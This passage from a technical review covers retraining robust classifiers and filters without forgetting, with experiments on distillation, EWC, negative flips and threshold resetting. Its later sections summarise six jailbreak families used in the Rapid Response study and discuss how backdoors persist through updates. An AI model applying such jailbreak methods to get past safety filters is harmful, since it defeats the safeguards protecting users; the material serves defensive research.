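Raising the encoder's learning rate a hundredfold lowered clean accuracy by more than 50 points. Varying the head's rate fivefold had almost no effect, but at 0.0001 the head learned too slowly. More recent work, such as *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026), still uses 0.0001 for adversarial training of the encoder and 0.005 for the head.

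These values won't suit every update. A deployed spam filter that keeps its two classes already has a trained head, so the main reason for the higher rate doesn't apply. The values are also specific to Adam, an optimizer that scales each weight's step by the size of its recent gradients, and can't be carried over to plain gradient descent. The attacks in this experiment were also weak, since each added one fixed pattern to every image. Their weakness may be why accuracy under attack is so close to clean accuracy.

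Freezing the encoder prevents forgetting in its weights but leaves the network vulnerable. When Zhou and colleagues used a traffic-sign dataset to train only the head against attacks, the attacks still succeeded more than half the time on average. Training the head changes how much weight it gives each feature, but an attack can still change the features.

Zhou and colleagues also tried freezing only the layers that matter most for robustness. For each layer $i$, they looked for the small change $\Delta\theta_i$ to its weights that raises the loss under attack $L_{\text{adv}}$ the most:

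$$s_i=\max_{\lVert\Delta\theta_i\rVert\le\gamma\lVert\theta_i\rVert} L_{\text{adv}}(\theta+\Delta\theta_i)-L_{\text{adv}}(\theta) .$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits the change to a fixed fraction of the layer's size. A layer with a low $s_i$ can change without much loss of robustness. After adversarial training, Zhou and colleagues froze all but the 20% of layers with the lowest $s_i$ and retrained those on clean images. Clean accuracy rose further as they retrained a larger share of the layers, while robustness fluctuated and tended to fall.

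Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is another kind of partial update, common for language models. It freezes a weight matrix $W$ and trains two narrow matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is added to it, giving $W+BA$. A 1,000 × 1,000 matrix has a million weights, but a rank-8 update trains only 16,000. Removing $BA$ undoes the update exactly. Until then, the update also changes the outputs for old inputs, so the model can still forget even though LoRA limits the kind of change an update can make.

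There is less evidence on LoRA in adversarial updates. *Small Data, Big Noise* (2026) describes adversarial training for text models with LoRA and similar methods. Training worked best with very small noise, at most 0.0001 per value, added at the embedding layer. The same kind of noise in deeper layers sharply reduced accuracy, probably because it created internal states that no real sentence would produce. Ngnawé and colleagues didn't test their attack-strength schedule with LoRA.

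When training time is short, the choice of starting model may matter more than any of these settings. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) ranks many combinations of model and training method. For full fine-tuning over five epochs, robustly pretrained models took the top three places.

### Overfitting is not forgetting

Robust accuracy can also fall during an update because the network overfits, even if it has forgotten nothing from earlier training. In one form of this, which Rice and colleagues call robust overfitting, the network keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but worse at resisting the same attack on new images. On CIFAR-10, robust test error reached a low of 43.2% soon after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training. On ImageNet, with attacks of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%.

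Clean accuracy may not reveal a loss of robustness. On CIFAR-10, clean error fell from 13.9% to 13.4% while robust error rose by eight percentage points. An operator who chose the version with the best clean accuracy would probably have released one of the less robust ones.

In catastrophic overfitting, a network trained on a weak attack such as FGSM suddenly loses its resistance to stronger, multi-step attacks but still does well against the attack it trains on. Rice and colleagues encountered this with FGSM steps of 10/255 and avoided it by reducing them to 7/255, although robust overfitting still occurred. The learning-rate schedule alone doesn't prevent catastrophic overfitting. *Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that it still occurred in long runs with the stepwise schedule normally used for PGD training.

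| Problem | What gets worse | What can still look good | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic forgetting | Accuracy on old data or old attacks | Accuracy on the new attacks | Test on held-out old data and old attacks |
| Robust overfitting | Resistance to the training attack on new inputs | Resistance to the same attack on training inputs | Run the training attack on held-out inputs |
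| Catastrophic overfitting | Resistance to stronger attacks | Resistance to the weak training attack | Run a stronger attack, even on training inputs |

The standard remedy for robust overfitting is early stopping: saving the network at intervals and keeping the version that does best on held-out data. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and used them to choose a version with a robust test error of 46.9%, compared with 46.7% for the best version in the run. Penalties on large weights and two methods of altering the training images all ended with higher robust error, between 48.8% and 55.2%. Smoother learning-rate schedules didn't prevent the overfitting either, and their best versions were less robust than the best from a schedule with sudden cuts.

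Combining several changes may reduce the need to stop early. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (Liu, 2023) found that accuracy against AutoAttack normally fell from 47.9% at its best to 41.1% at the end of training. With a squared-error loss and random blanking of parts of the images, it fell only from 49.8% to 47.4%. A schedule in which the learning rate rises and then falls to zero also helped when combined with either change. But with a rescaled version of the squared-error loss, training failed at the usual starting rate of 0.1, and Liu had to lower the rate to 0.001. An operator who changes the loss should therefore tune the learning rate again.

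### A practical order for tuning

Before tuning, the operator should set aside separate validation sets for recent benign inputs, undisguised attacks, old attacks and new attacks. All variants of one original attack should go in the same split, and it helps to keep at least one entire family of new attacks out of training. Where possible, the operator should generate the attacks afresh against each candidate model. The operator should also reserve a final test set and not use it for any of these choices.

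The learning rate comes first, because a rate that is too high can ruin the results whatever the other settings are. The operator can run short updates at several rates, each about a tenth of the one before, and measure the loss on old data after the first few hundred steps and again at the end. The best rate is usually the highest one at which the model learns the new attacks without a large early rise in that loss. If every rate at which the model learns the attacks causes such a rise, the operator can start lower and increase the rate over the first epochs.

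The operator should adjust attack strength next. If clean accuracy stays low for many epochs, the attacks are probably too strong too early, and increasing their strength gradually should help. If clean accuracy is good but resistance to old attacks falls, the operator should shorten the period of weak attacks or replay the old attacks from the start.

Separate learning rates and frozen layers are worth trying if the classifier still forgets after that. Both change how fast the network learns, so the operator should recheck the main learning rate afterwards.

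The operator chooses the stopping point last, from versions of the classifier saved during training. If the attack strength increases over time, only versions saved after it reaches its target have trained on the full attack. Among those, the operator can set a minimum accuracy on each old attack and a maximum false-positive rate, then pick the version that catches the most new attacks. The 1,000 examples that were enough for Rice and colleagues are too few to measure a low false-positive rate. At a rate of 0.5%, they would produce about five false alarms, while 100,000 benign inputs would produce about 500.

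## How can the new model be kept close to the old one?

A low learning rate limits how far each training step moves the classifier, but many small steps can still add up to a large change. A more direct approach is to penalise or forbid changes that take the new model away from the old one. These constraints can apply to the model's outputs, its weights, or the directions in which the weights may move. Each kind has reduced forgetting in some experiments, but constraints can also preserve the old model's mistakes.

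### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. In an update, the old model is the teacher and the new one is the student. The loss on an input $x$ with label $y$ becomes

$$L\big(p_{\text{new}}(x),y\big)+\lambda\sum_c p_{\text{old},c}(x)\log\frac{p_{\text{old},c}(x)}{p_{\text{new},c}(x)} .$$

Here $p_{\text{old},c}$ and $p_{\text{new},c}$ are the probabilities that the two models give to class $c$. The sum, known as the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is zero when the models give the same probabilities and grows as those probabilities become more different. If the old model gives an email a 0.9 probability of being spam and the new one gives it 0.6, the divergence is about 0.23.

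With the usual classification loss, adding this penalty is equivalent to training on a blend of the label and the old model's answer. The probability that minimises the loss on a single input is

$$p_{\text{new}}=\frac{y+\lambda\,p_{\text{old}}}{1+\lambda},$$

where $y$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Suppose the old detector gives a new attack only a 0.05 probability of being an attack. With $\lambda=1$, the best the new detector can do on that input is 0.525, just above a threshold of 0.5. With $\lambda=2$, it is 0.37, so the detector will miss the attack however long it trains. The operator can avoid this by applying the penalty only to older inputs, or by keeping $\lambda$ small.

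Distillation doesn't require old data. Learning without Forgetting, which Li and Hoiem published in 2017, compares the two models on the new training inputs, so the operator has to keep only the old model. But agreement on new inputs doesn't guarantee agreement on old ones that look different. (The logit-distance penalty of Dai and colleagues looks similar, but it compares one model's outputs on two versions of an input, not two models' outputs on the same input.)

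Zhou and Hua's method, Anisotropic and Isotropic Replay (AIR), tries to cover more of the old inputs without storing them. It makes substitutes from the new data by adding random noise to images and blending pairs of images. It then trains the new model to give outputs similar to the old model's on these substitutes. Zhou and Hua report that AIR performed nearly as well as training on all the attacks together, and sometimes better. But noisy or blended versions of new attacks may look nothing like an old attack of a different type.

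A teacher can also be a model trained on clean inputs. In learnable boundary guided adversarial training (LBGAT), which Cui and colleagues proposed in 2021, a clean model $g$ and a robust model $f$ train side by side. In simplified form, the loss is

$$\lVert f(x')-g(x)\rVert_2^2+\gamma\,L\big(g(x),y\big),$$

where $x'$ is the attacked version of $x$. The robust model learns to give an attacked image the logits that the clean model gives the original. On CIFAR-100, published results for LBGAT show 60.4% clean accuracy and 29.3% against AutoAttack, compared with 60.2% and 26.9% for TRADES on the same network design. Clean guidance is a remedy for lost clean accuracy, though. A clean model has no defences against old attacks to pass on.

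### Several earlier versions as teachers

Forgetting can also happen within a single run of adversarial training, because the attacks change as the network changes. Wang and Ding (2025) tested this in *Exploring the Forgetting in Adversarial Training*.

In one test, they divided a training run into five equal stages and saved the attacked images that the network classified correctly during each stage. They then tested the finished network on all the saved images. Accuracy on each set was 100% when they collected it, so a lower figure means that the network now misclassifies some of those images. The table shows results for attacks that limit the change to each pixel value. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. The last column shows results for their own training method, described below.

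| Dataset | Stage 1 images | Stage 5 images | Average over all stages | Average with their method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.4% | 90.2% | 90.0% | 95.7% |
| House numbers | 88.6% | 90.2% | 91.3% | 96.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.7% | 89.4% | 86.5% | 93.5% |
| TinyImageNet | 59.0% | 75.8% | 75.6% | 83.7% |

On CIFAR-10 and the house-number images, the finished network did almost as badly on the newest images as on the oldest. Much of the loss there seems to come from the network constantly changing which images it gets right, rather than gradually losing what it learned early. On CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, it did clearly worse on the oldest images than on the newest. The test leaves out images that the network first got wrong and later got right, so these losses don't mean that its overall robustness fell.

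In the other test, Wang and Ding saved all the attacked images from the end of each stage, then trained one new network on the sets in sequence, without returning to earlier ones. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on the first set fell from 93.3% to 42.2%. This setup is closer to an operator retraining on each new batch of collected attacks than to ordinary adversarial training.

Their remedy saves a copy of the network every 20 epochs and uses all the saved copies as teachers. For each attacked image $x'_i$, the training loss includes

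$$\frac{\lambda}{\sum_j w_{ij}}\sum_j w_{ij}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_j(x'_i)\,\Vert\,p_{\text{new}}(x'_i)\big),$$

where $p_j$ is the output of teacher $j$ and $w_{ij}$ is the probability that this teacher gives to the correct class. If three teachers give the correct class probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, they receive 70%, 20% and 10% of the weight. This reduces the influence of a teacher that is wrong when another is right. But because the formula divides by the sum of the weights, three teachers that each give the correct class only 0.1 still exert the full pull $\lambda$ together. The weighting therefore doesn't protect the student from a mistake that all the teachers share.

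The next table shows results on CIFAR-10 with PGD training. Replay here drew on a memory of 500,000 attacked images.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| PGD alone | 85.3% | 47.7% |
| With replay | 82.7% | 47.8% |
| With one earlier version as teacher | 83.8% | 50.5% |
| With several earlier versions as teachers | 84.5% | 51.6% |

Most of the improvement came from using even one teacher. Using several added another 1.2 points of robust accuracy, but only 0.5 points in a similar comparison with TRADES. The paper's text says clean accuracy did not fall, but it fell by 0.8 points with PGD training and rose by 1.6 with TRADES. The gain was also smaller when the starting network was stronger. For a large network already trained on a million generated images, the teachers raised accuracy against AutoAttack from 63.3% to 64.0%.

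The teachers also reduced robust overfitting. With TRADES alone, accuracy against PGD dropped by 3.3 points between the best version and the last one, compared with 0.6 points with earlier versions as teachers. Wang and Ding suggest that forgetting may be one cause of robust overfitting. The improvement could also come from distillation making it harder for the network to memorise its training images, and their experiments don't separate the two explanations.

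A moderate weight $\lambda$ on staying close to the teachers worked best. With TRADES, accuracy against AutoAttack was 50.3% at $\lambda=0.05$, 51.2% at 0.5 and 49.9% at 3. Wang and Ding used only versions from a single training run as teachers. An operator could use past releases of a classifier in the same way, but would have to store them and run each one on every training input.

### Limiting changes to the weights

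Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, makes it costly to change the weights that matter most for old data. It adds a penalty to the loss on new data:

$$L_{\text{new}}(\theta)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2 .$$

The importance $F_i$ of weight $i$ is the average squared gradient of the old model's log-probability for a class with respect to that weight. A large $F_i$ means small changes to the weight strongly affect the old model's answers. $F_i$ is an estimate of the curvature of the old loss.

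If the new loss for one weight is a parabola with curvature $k$, the penalty lets the weight move only a fraction $k/(k+\lambda F_i)$ of the distance from its old value to the parabola's lowest point. Here $F_i$ is the weight's importance and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If $k$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, a weight with importance 10 moves 9% of the way and one with importance 0.1 moves 91%. Low-rank updates restrict the form of the change but not its size.

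The operator needs old data only once, to compute how important each weight is. That data should include attacks as well as clean inputs, because a weight that has little effect on clean inputs may be essential for resisting attacks.

Results with EWC vary. In Wang and Ding's CIFAR-10 comparison, EWC with PGD training raised accuracy against AutoAttack by 1.8 points but lowered clean accuracy by 2.1 points. Distillation from one earlier version did better on both measures. In *Maintaining Adversarial Robustness in Continuous Learning*, Ru, Cao and colleagues (2024) found that EWC did little better than no constraint when they combined it with a defence that makes the loss less sensitive to changes in the input. They suggest that the two penalties push the weights in conflicting directions, but didn't test this directly.

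Weight averaging is simpler. The operator trains the new model without any constraint and then moves it part of the way back:

$$\theta=(1-a)\,\theta_{\text{old}}+a\,\theta_{\text{new}} .$$

If both losses are parabolas along the line between the two models, with the old model minimizing the old loss and the new model minimizing the new loss, the halfway point is a good compromise. Each loss grows with the square of the distance from its lowest point, so the halfway point has only a quarter of the rise in old loss and keeps three quarters of the improvement on new attacks. The operator can try several values of $a$, the position along the line, on validation data without further training.

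Averaging the weights of two separately trained networks can produce a network that fails, even if both originals perform well, because the same internal feature can sit in different places in each. Averaging is more likely to work when the new model started from the old one's weights and was trained only briefly. Networks that store running averages of their internal values may need those averages recomputed after the merge.

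There is little direct evidence on averaging an old and an updated classifier in adversarial retraining. A related technique, averaging the weights continuously during one training run, gave small gains in results that Wang and Ding list for a large CIFAR-10 network. With TRADES, accuracy against AutoAttack rose from 53.0% to 53.8%, and clean accuracy hardly changed.

### Restricting the direction of an update

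Some changes to the weights have no effect on old inputs. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$, a change $\Delta W$ leaves the output the same whenever $x\,\Delta W=0$. Gradient projection uses this by removing from each update any part that would alter the layer's output on old data:

$$g_{\text{projected}}=g-PP^{\top}g .$$

Here $g$ is the gradient and the columns of $P$ are the directions to protect. If the protected direction is (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.4, 0.3), the projected gradient is (0, 0.3).

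The operator passes a sample of old inputs through the network and uses singular value decomposition to find the directions in which each layer's inputs vary most. Protecting every direction would stop the layer from learning, so the method protects only enough of them to account for a chosen share of the variation.

An update can leave a classifier's output on an old input unchanged and still make the classifier less robust around that input. Suppose a classifier computes the score $w\cdot x$ with weights (1, 0.1), and a positive score means "spam". The input (1, 0) has a score of 1. An attacker who can change each value by up to 0.3 can lower the score to 0.67, which is still positive. If an update changes the weights to (1, 4.1), the original input still has a score of 1, but the same attacker can now lower it to −0.53.

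Double Gradient Projection, the method of Ru and colleagues, therefore protects a second set of directions, so that both the layer outputs and their sensitivity to the original input stay about the same. To save computation, the method preserves only the sum of each output's sensitivities to all the input values, which is a weaker condition than preserving each sensitivity. Sensitivities of (0.1, −0.1) and (5, −5) both sum to zero, but an attacker can change the output far more with the second pair.

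Ru and colleagues trained networks on sequences of ten tasks, such as groups of ten classes from CIFAR-100 or handwritten digits with the pixels in a different order for each task. After the later tasks, their method kept more robustness on earlier ones than combinations of existing methods did, especially against AutoAttack. On the CIFAR-100 tasks, its clean accuracy was slightly lower than that of a method that protects only outputs. Ru and colleagues suggest this is because the extra protected directions leave less room for learning. The attacks they used were somewhat weaker than is usual in this field.

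Applying the method to a spam or malware filter would be difficult. In the small example above, the only way to keep the sensitivity exactly the same is to leave the weights unchanged, and a network's first layer has the same problem. Ru and colleagues avoid it by giving each task its own first layer. This requires identifying the task each input belongs to, but a filter's operator doesn't know in advance which attack, if any, the filter is facing. Their experiments also cover only new tasks and don't test new attacks on the same task.

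### Decisions that change from right to wrong

An update can raise average accuracy and still break decisions that used to be correct. The negative flip rate is the share of inputs on which this happens:

$$\text{NFR}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbb{1}\big[f_{\text{old}}(x_i)=y_i\ \text{and}\ f_{\text{new}}(x_i)\neq y_i\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Inputs that change from wrong to right are positive flips. The table shows an update that raises accuracy from 90% to 92%, with 3% negative flips and 5% positive flips.

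| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 87% | 3% | 90% |
| Old model wrong | 5% | 5% | 10% |
| Total | 92% | 8% | 100% |

Three of every eight errors the new model makes are on inputs that the old model handled correctly. The two accuracy figures alone aren't enough to calculate this share, because accuracy could rise from 90% to 92% with a negative flip rate anywhere between 0 and 8%.

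Ghiani, Angioni and colleagues (2025) point out in *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* that forgetting, measured as the fall in accuracy on old data between two versions, equals the negative flip rate minus the positive flip rate. In the example, that is 3% minus 5%, or −2%, so a test for forgetting would show only an improvement. But each negative flip on malware lets a known threat back in. Attackers can reuse old samples or modify them slightly. Signatures, which recognize exact files, may still catch the unmodified samples but can miss the variants.

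Positive-congruent training (PCT), which Yan and colleagues proposed in 2021, is a form of distillation that aims to reduce negative flips. It adds this penalty for each training input:

$$\lambda\big(\alpha+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x)=y]\big)\cdot\tfrac12\lVert h_{\text{new}}(x)-h_{\text{old}}(x)\rVert_2^2 ,$$

where $h$ denotes the logits. The constant $\alpha$ ties the new model to the old one on every input, and $\beta$ strengthens the tie where the old model was right. If $\alpha=0$, the penalty ignores inputs that the old model got wrong. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, the tie on the old model's mistakes is still two thirds as strong as the tie on its correct answers.

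### Negative flips under attack

*Robustness-Congruent Adversarial Training for Secure Machine Learning Model Updates* (Angioni, Demetrio and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to robustness. A robustness negative flip is an input for which an attack fails against the old model but succeeds against the new one. The tester runs the attack separately on each model, because the adversarial example that fools the new model may differ from the one made for the old model.

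In a comparison of seven published robust classifiers for CIFAR-10, replacing one with another that was more robust on average still caused robustness negative flips, in which images lose the protection they had under the old model, on roughly 2% to 6% of test images. In one case, robust error fell from 41.55% to 40.65% because 7.2% of images gained protection while 6.3% lost it.

Their method, robustness-congruent adversarial training (RCAT), starts from the more robust replacement and fine-tunes it on attacked images with the loss

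$$\gamma L\big(y,h(x')\big)+\alpha D\big(h(x'),h_{\text{src}}(x')\big)+\beta\,\mathbb{1}[f_{\text{old}}(x')=y]\,D\big(h(x'),h_{\text{old}}(x')\big).$$

$D$ is half the squared distance between two sets of logits, and the three constants add up to 1. The $\alpha$ term keeps the new model close to the replacement it started from, $h_{\text{src}}$. The $\beta$ term keeps it close to the old model, but only on attacked images that the old model classifies correctly, so the new model isn't directly trained to copy the old one's mistakes.

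Angioni and colleagues tested ten replacements that improved both clean and robust accuracy but caused many robustness negative flips. They fine-tuned each for 12 epochs and attacked 2,000 test images with a 50-step version of PGD. The table gives averages over the ten cases. "PCT with attacks" applies the PCT loss to attacked images.

| Update | Clean error | Negative flips | Robust error | Robustness negative flips |
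|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement only | 12.1% | 2.9% | 39.2% | 4.9% |
| PCT | 7.4% | 1.3% | 54.3% | 16.0% |
| PCT with attacks | 9.5% | 1.7% | 43.6% | 7.1% |
| RCAT | 10.4% | 1.9% | 39.5% | 4.7% |

PCT more than halved the negative flips on clean images but badly damaged robustness. In the worst case, robust error rose from 40.7% to 84.1%. PCT trained only on clean images, so its penalty kept the logits stable on those images but not on the perturbed images near them, where attacks succeed. An operator who tracked only accuracy and negative flips on clean images would have chosen the most vulnerable model in the table.

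RCAT avoided this damage, but it reduced robustness negative flips by only 0.18 points, or about four images in 2,000. Its main benefit was on clean images, where negative flips fell by a third. The changes may have been small because Angioni and colleagues gave the correct labels a weight of only 0.05 or 0.1 in every configuration they tried, while the rest of the loss kept the model close to the replacement or the old model.

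They also prove that, under standard assumptions, limiting errors on inputs that the old model got right does not slow the rate at which a learner approaches the best permitted model as its data grows. This result is about the long-run rate, so it can't be used to predict how many flips will remain after a particular update. The proof also assumes that the training data is independent of the old model, which isn't true when an operator replays the old model's training data.

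### Negative flips in Android malware detection

Ghiani and colleagues measured flips in malware detectors updated every three months. One of their datasets, ELSA, contains 75,000 Android apps from 2017 to 2019, a tenth of them malware. Another, TESSERACT, covers 2014 to 2018. The main detector was a small neural network that reads features such as an app's permissions and the functions it calls. After each update, they compared the new version with the previous one on test apps from the current period and all earlier ones. The table shows averages over five runs, with flips as a share of malware.

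| Update | ELSA, malware detected | ELSA, negative flips | TESSERACT, malware detected | TESSERACT, negative flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New data only | 84.0% | 3.2% | 84.9% | 2.9% |
| EWC | 83.9% | 3.4% | 84.9% | 2.9% |
| Distillation | 84.5% | 1.5% | 84.6% | 1.9% |
| PCT | 83.7% | 1.1% | 81.3% | 1.8% |
| All old and new data | 87.1% | 1.2% | 92.3% | 0.5% |

EWC made almost no difference, possibly because its penalty was very weak ($\lambda=0.001$). Ordinary distillation halved the flips on ELSA and removed about a third of them on TESSERACT, with little or no loss of detection. PCT reduced them further but detected 3.6 points less malware on TESSERACT than an update with no constraint. Training on all the data gave the best detection on both datasets and by far the fewest flips on TESSERACT, so these constraints are mainly useful where keeping all the data or retraining on it is impractical.

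PCT reduced malware detection more on apps from the current and future periods. On TESSERACT, detection of this malware fell from 70.8% to 61.9%, while negative flips fell from 2.1% to 0.8%. For a larger neural network that reads an app's instructions directly, PCT cut flips on ELSA from 7.1% to 3.4% but reduced detection from 76.3% to 63.9%.

Part of such a reduction can be misleading, because a detector that catches less malware has fewer correct detections to lose, and one that never flags anything has none. These experiments used $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.5$, so the penalty also discouraged the new model from detecting malware that the old one had missed. In a separate test, Ghiani and colleagues found that raising $\alpha$ reduced both negative flips and the F1 score, a measure that combines the detection rate with the share of flags that are correct.

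In another experiment, the detector learned to identify 100 malware families in groups of ten. Adding PCT to a combination of EWC and replay raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 78.0% and cut negative flips from 9.7% to 7.5%. Adding it to replay alone reduced flips only slightly and didn't improve accuracy.

The updates in this study followed the ordinary evolution of apps, which includes changes malware authors make to avoid detection, but nobody attacked these particular detectors. The ELSA dataset also excludes apps flagged by only one to nine antivirus scanners. Decisions on such ambiguous apps may flip more often, so the rates could be higher in practice.

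### Preserving old mistakes and backdoors

If the old model wrongly accepts a type of fraudulent email, distillation on similar emails trains the new model to accept them too. Restricting the penalty to inputs that the old model got right helps only if the labels are correct. If an attacker's email is labeled "legitimate" and the old model also accepts it, PCT counts the mistake as a correct answer and gives that email extra weight.

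Backdoors are harder to exclude. An operator who checks the old model only on data without the trigger will see no reason to distrust it as a teacher. The same is true of poisoned earlier versions in a group of teachers. EWC and weight averaging keep the new model near weights that already contain the backdoor. Gradient projection can also preserve the backdoor if the old data used to choose the protected directions includes inputs with the trigger.

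A weaker constraint leaves more room to correct such faults, but it won't remove a backdoor by itself. If retraining starts from the old weights and the data contain no correctly labelled examples with the trigger, the loss does little to change the new model's response to the trigger. When an operator suspects that the old model contains a backdoor, it is safer to tie the new model to a trusted earlier version, or to use no tie at all.

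## How should an update be calibrated and tested before release?

Retraining shifts a classifier's scores, so an updated model needs its own threshold. The operator should choose one at which the new model flags the same share of benign inputs as the old model did, then check whether it catches more attacks at that rate. False alarms can rise sharply for one group of users while the overall rate stays the same, so the operator also needs separate tests for the groups most at risk. The operator also needs a way to undo the release.

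### Resetting the threshold

The operator needs a large sample of recent benign inputs that neither model has trained on to reset the threshold. Suppose the old model flags 500 of 100,000 such inputs, a false-positive rate of 0.5%. The operator runs the new model on the same inputs, sorts them by score, and puts the new threshold between the 500th and 501st highest scores so that the new model also flags 500.

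Detection rates are comparable only after this reset. The results might look like this:

| | Threshold | False-positive rate | New attacks caught | Old attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 0.50 | 0.5% | 40% | 90% |
| New model, old threshold | 0.50 | 1.5% | 75% | 92% |
| New model, reset threshold | 0.71 | 0.5% | 62% | 86% |

At the same false-positive rate, the new model catches far more new attacks than the old model, but its detection rate on old attacks is four points lower. At the old threshold, the new model catches more of both, but it also flags three times as many benign inputs. The old model would also have caught more attacks with a lower threshold.

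An old threshold can be a very poor fit for a new model, even when the training data hasn't changed. *PIDS-Bench* reports five training runs of the same prompt-injection detector that differed only in random seed. The thresholds that gave the best F1 score on validation data ranged from 0.01 to 0.904, although the F1 score on test data was about 0.988 in every run.

The reset threshold is an estimate. For a target false-positive rate of 0.5%, the true rate will usually be between about 0.46% and 0.54% if the threshold is set on 100,000 benign inputs, and between about 0.36% and 0.64% if it is set on 10,000. The operator should therefore measure the final rate on a separate benign sample.

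### When only some scores have moved

Retraining can raise the log-odds of every input by the same amount, for example when attacks make up a larger share of the training data. Resetting the threshold then restores every old decision. This works for any change that keeps the inputs in the same order by score, but not if some benign inputs now score above others that used to rank higher.

Suppose 5% of benign requests to a filter concern computer security. The old model flags 2.4% of these and 0.4% of the rest, or 0.5% overall. After retraining and a reset of the flagging threshold, the new model flags 8.1% of the security requests and 0.1% of the rest. The overall rate is still 0.5%, but people who ask about security now get more than three times as many false alarms.

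*PIDS-Bench* shows that adjusting the threshold can do little about this kind of error. One of its tests uses 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention subjects such as security or system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a language model). At a threshold of 0.5, the detector with an F1 score of about 0.988 flagged 31% of them. Among all thresholds that kept the F1 score at 0.95 or higher, the lowest false-positive rate was 22.6% for this detector, and 24.1% and 27.7% for two others.

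The false alarms persisted because the detector misclassified harmless prompts with high confidence. In one training run, 32% of a larger set of harmless prompts scored 0.9 or higher and 63% scored 0.1 or lower. A threshold high enough to allow the high-scoring prompts would also have let many attacks through.

The researchers also tried temperature scaling, which divides every logit by the same number to make a model's probabilities less extreme. It roughly halved the average gap between the detector's confidence and how often it was right. The false-positive rate at a threshold of 0.5 stayed at 38.3% on the larger set, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the inputs unchanged, so resetting the threshold afterwards would not help either.

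These prompts were selected to be difficult, so the rates don't predict how often the detectors would flag ordinary traffic. But the rates do show that an operator who finds a problem like this needs better training data or a better model, because changing the threshold won't fix it.

### Rapid Response: retraining on a few jailbreaks

A jailbreak is a prompt designed to make a language model give harmful answers that it would normally refuse. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak from a few examples. The filter was Llama Guard 2, a language model trained to classify requests as safe or unsafe. It checked prompts before they reached one of three other models, including GPT-4o.

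They used six kinds of jailbreak. For each one, they kept an altered version out of training to imitate attackers who adapt.

| Attack | Version seen in training | Altered version, used only in tests |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request until it works | Also translates or misspells words and adds random characters |
| ReNeLLM | Hides the request in a table or computer program to complete | Hides it in a paragraph to complete |
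| Skeleton Key | Asks the model to add a warning instead of refusing | Also asks it to begin with a phrase of agreement |
| Many-shot | Fills the prompt with examples of a model complying | Uses more examples |
| Crescendo | Works up to the request over several messages | Encodes the messages |
| Cipher | Encodes the request with a simple cipher or number codes | Uses Morse code |

In the next step, proliferation, Peng and colleagues asked a language model 1,000 times for each type of attack to summarize the strategy of an observed jailbreak and write a similar one with a different harmful aim. Some of the resulting prompts were harmless, such as an imitation of Skeleton Key that asked how to build a device from household items to warn a community of an emergency. The training sets contained about as many attacks as the model had been asked to write, so few of the harmless prompts can have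 been removed. Labeling these prompts as attacks teaches the filter to flag harmless requests.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned the filter with LoRA for one pass through the data, using equal numbers of attacks and benign prompts. The benign prompts came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Training on a balanced mix like this tends to raise scores, and they reset the threshold to give the same refusal rate as before.

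After the filter trained on one observed example of each attack and its synthetic variants, the success rate of new attacks of the same types fell by 99.6% on average. The success rate of the altered versions fell by 93.6%.

Proliferation accounted for much of the improvement. The average attack success rate over both kinds of test was 12% without it and about 1.3% with 1,000 proliferation attempts per attack type. The choice of model for writing the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest cut the remaining successes by about 40%, though stronger models did not always do better than weaker ones.

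Peng and colleagues also tried four other defences. One used a language model to write text patterns that match the attacks. These patterns blocked familiar attacks well after a single example of each, but did much worse on altered versions. They have no threshold to reset, because a prompt either matches a pattern or doesn't.

All five defences increased refusals of benign WildChat prompts. Retraining the filter increased them least, and Peng and colleagues describe this increase as minimal. They set the filter's threshold on the training data, which may explain some of the increase. A model tends to give lower attack scores to benign prompts it has trained on than to new ones, so a threshold set this way will probably be too low for new prompts.

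The small increase may also make the method look safer than it is. Peng and colleagues point out that the original filter was probably not trained on WildChat, while the updated one was. The increase may be small partly because the updated filter learned what WildChat prompts look like. A company whose users write different prompts might see a larger increase. WildChat's creators had also filtered the prompts for inappropriate content, which probably removed many of the harmless but borderline requests that a filter is most likely to flag.

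To separate these effects, an operator could test both versions of the filter on benign prompts from a source that neither was trained on. The operator could also test a third version, fine-tuned on only the benign training prompts. If this version refuses fewer prompts from WildChat but not from the outside source, the filter has mainly adapted to WildChat.

The experiment covers a single update against all six attacks at once, so it doesn't show whether repeated updates would make the filter forget earlier defences. The benchmark also doesn't test whether the filter still blocks undisguised harmful requests, which an operator would need to check before release. The attackers couldn't probe the updated filter and try again, as real attackers would.

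### Measuring refusals on real traffic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude language models, has published refusal rates from its own users' traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes classifiers trained mostly on synthetic examples, which a language model generates from a written list of harmful and harmless topics called a constitution. One classifier checks the user's prompt, and another checks the model's answer as it appears.

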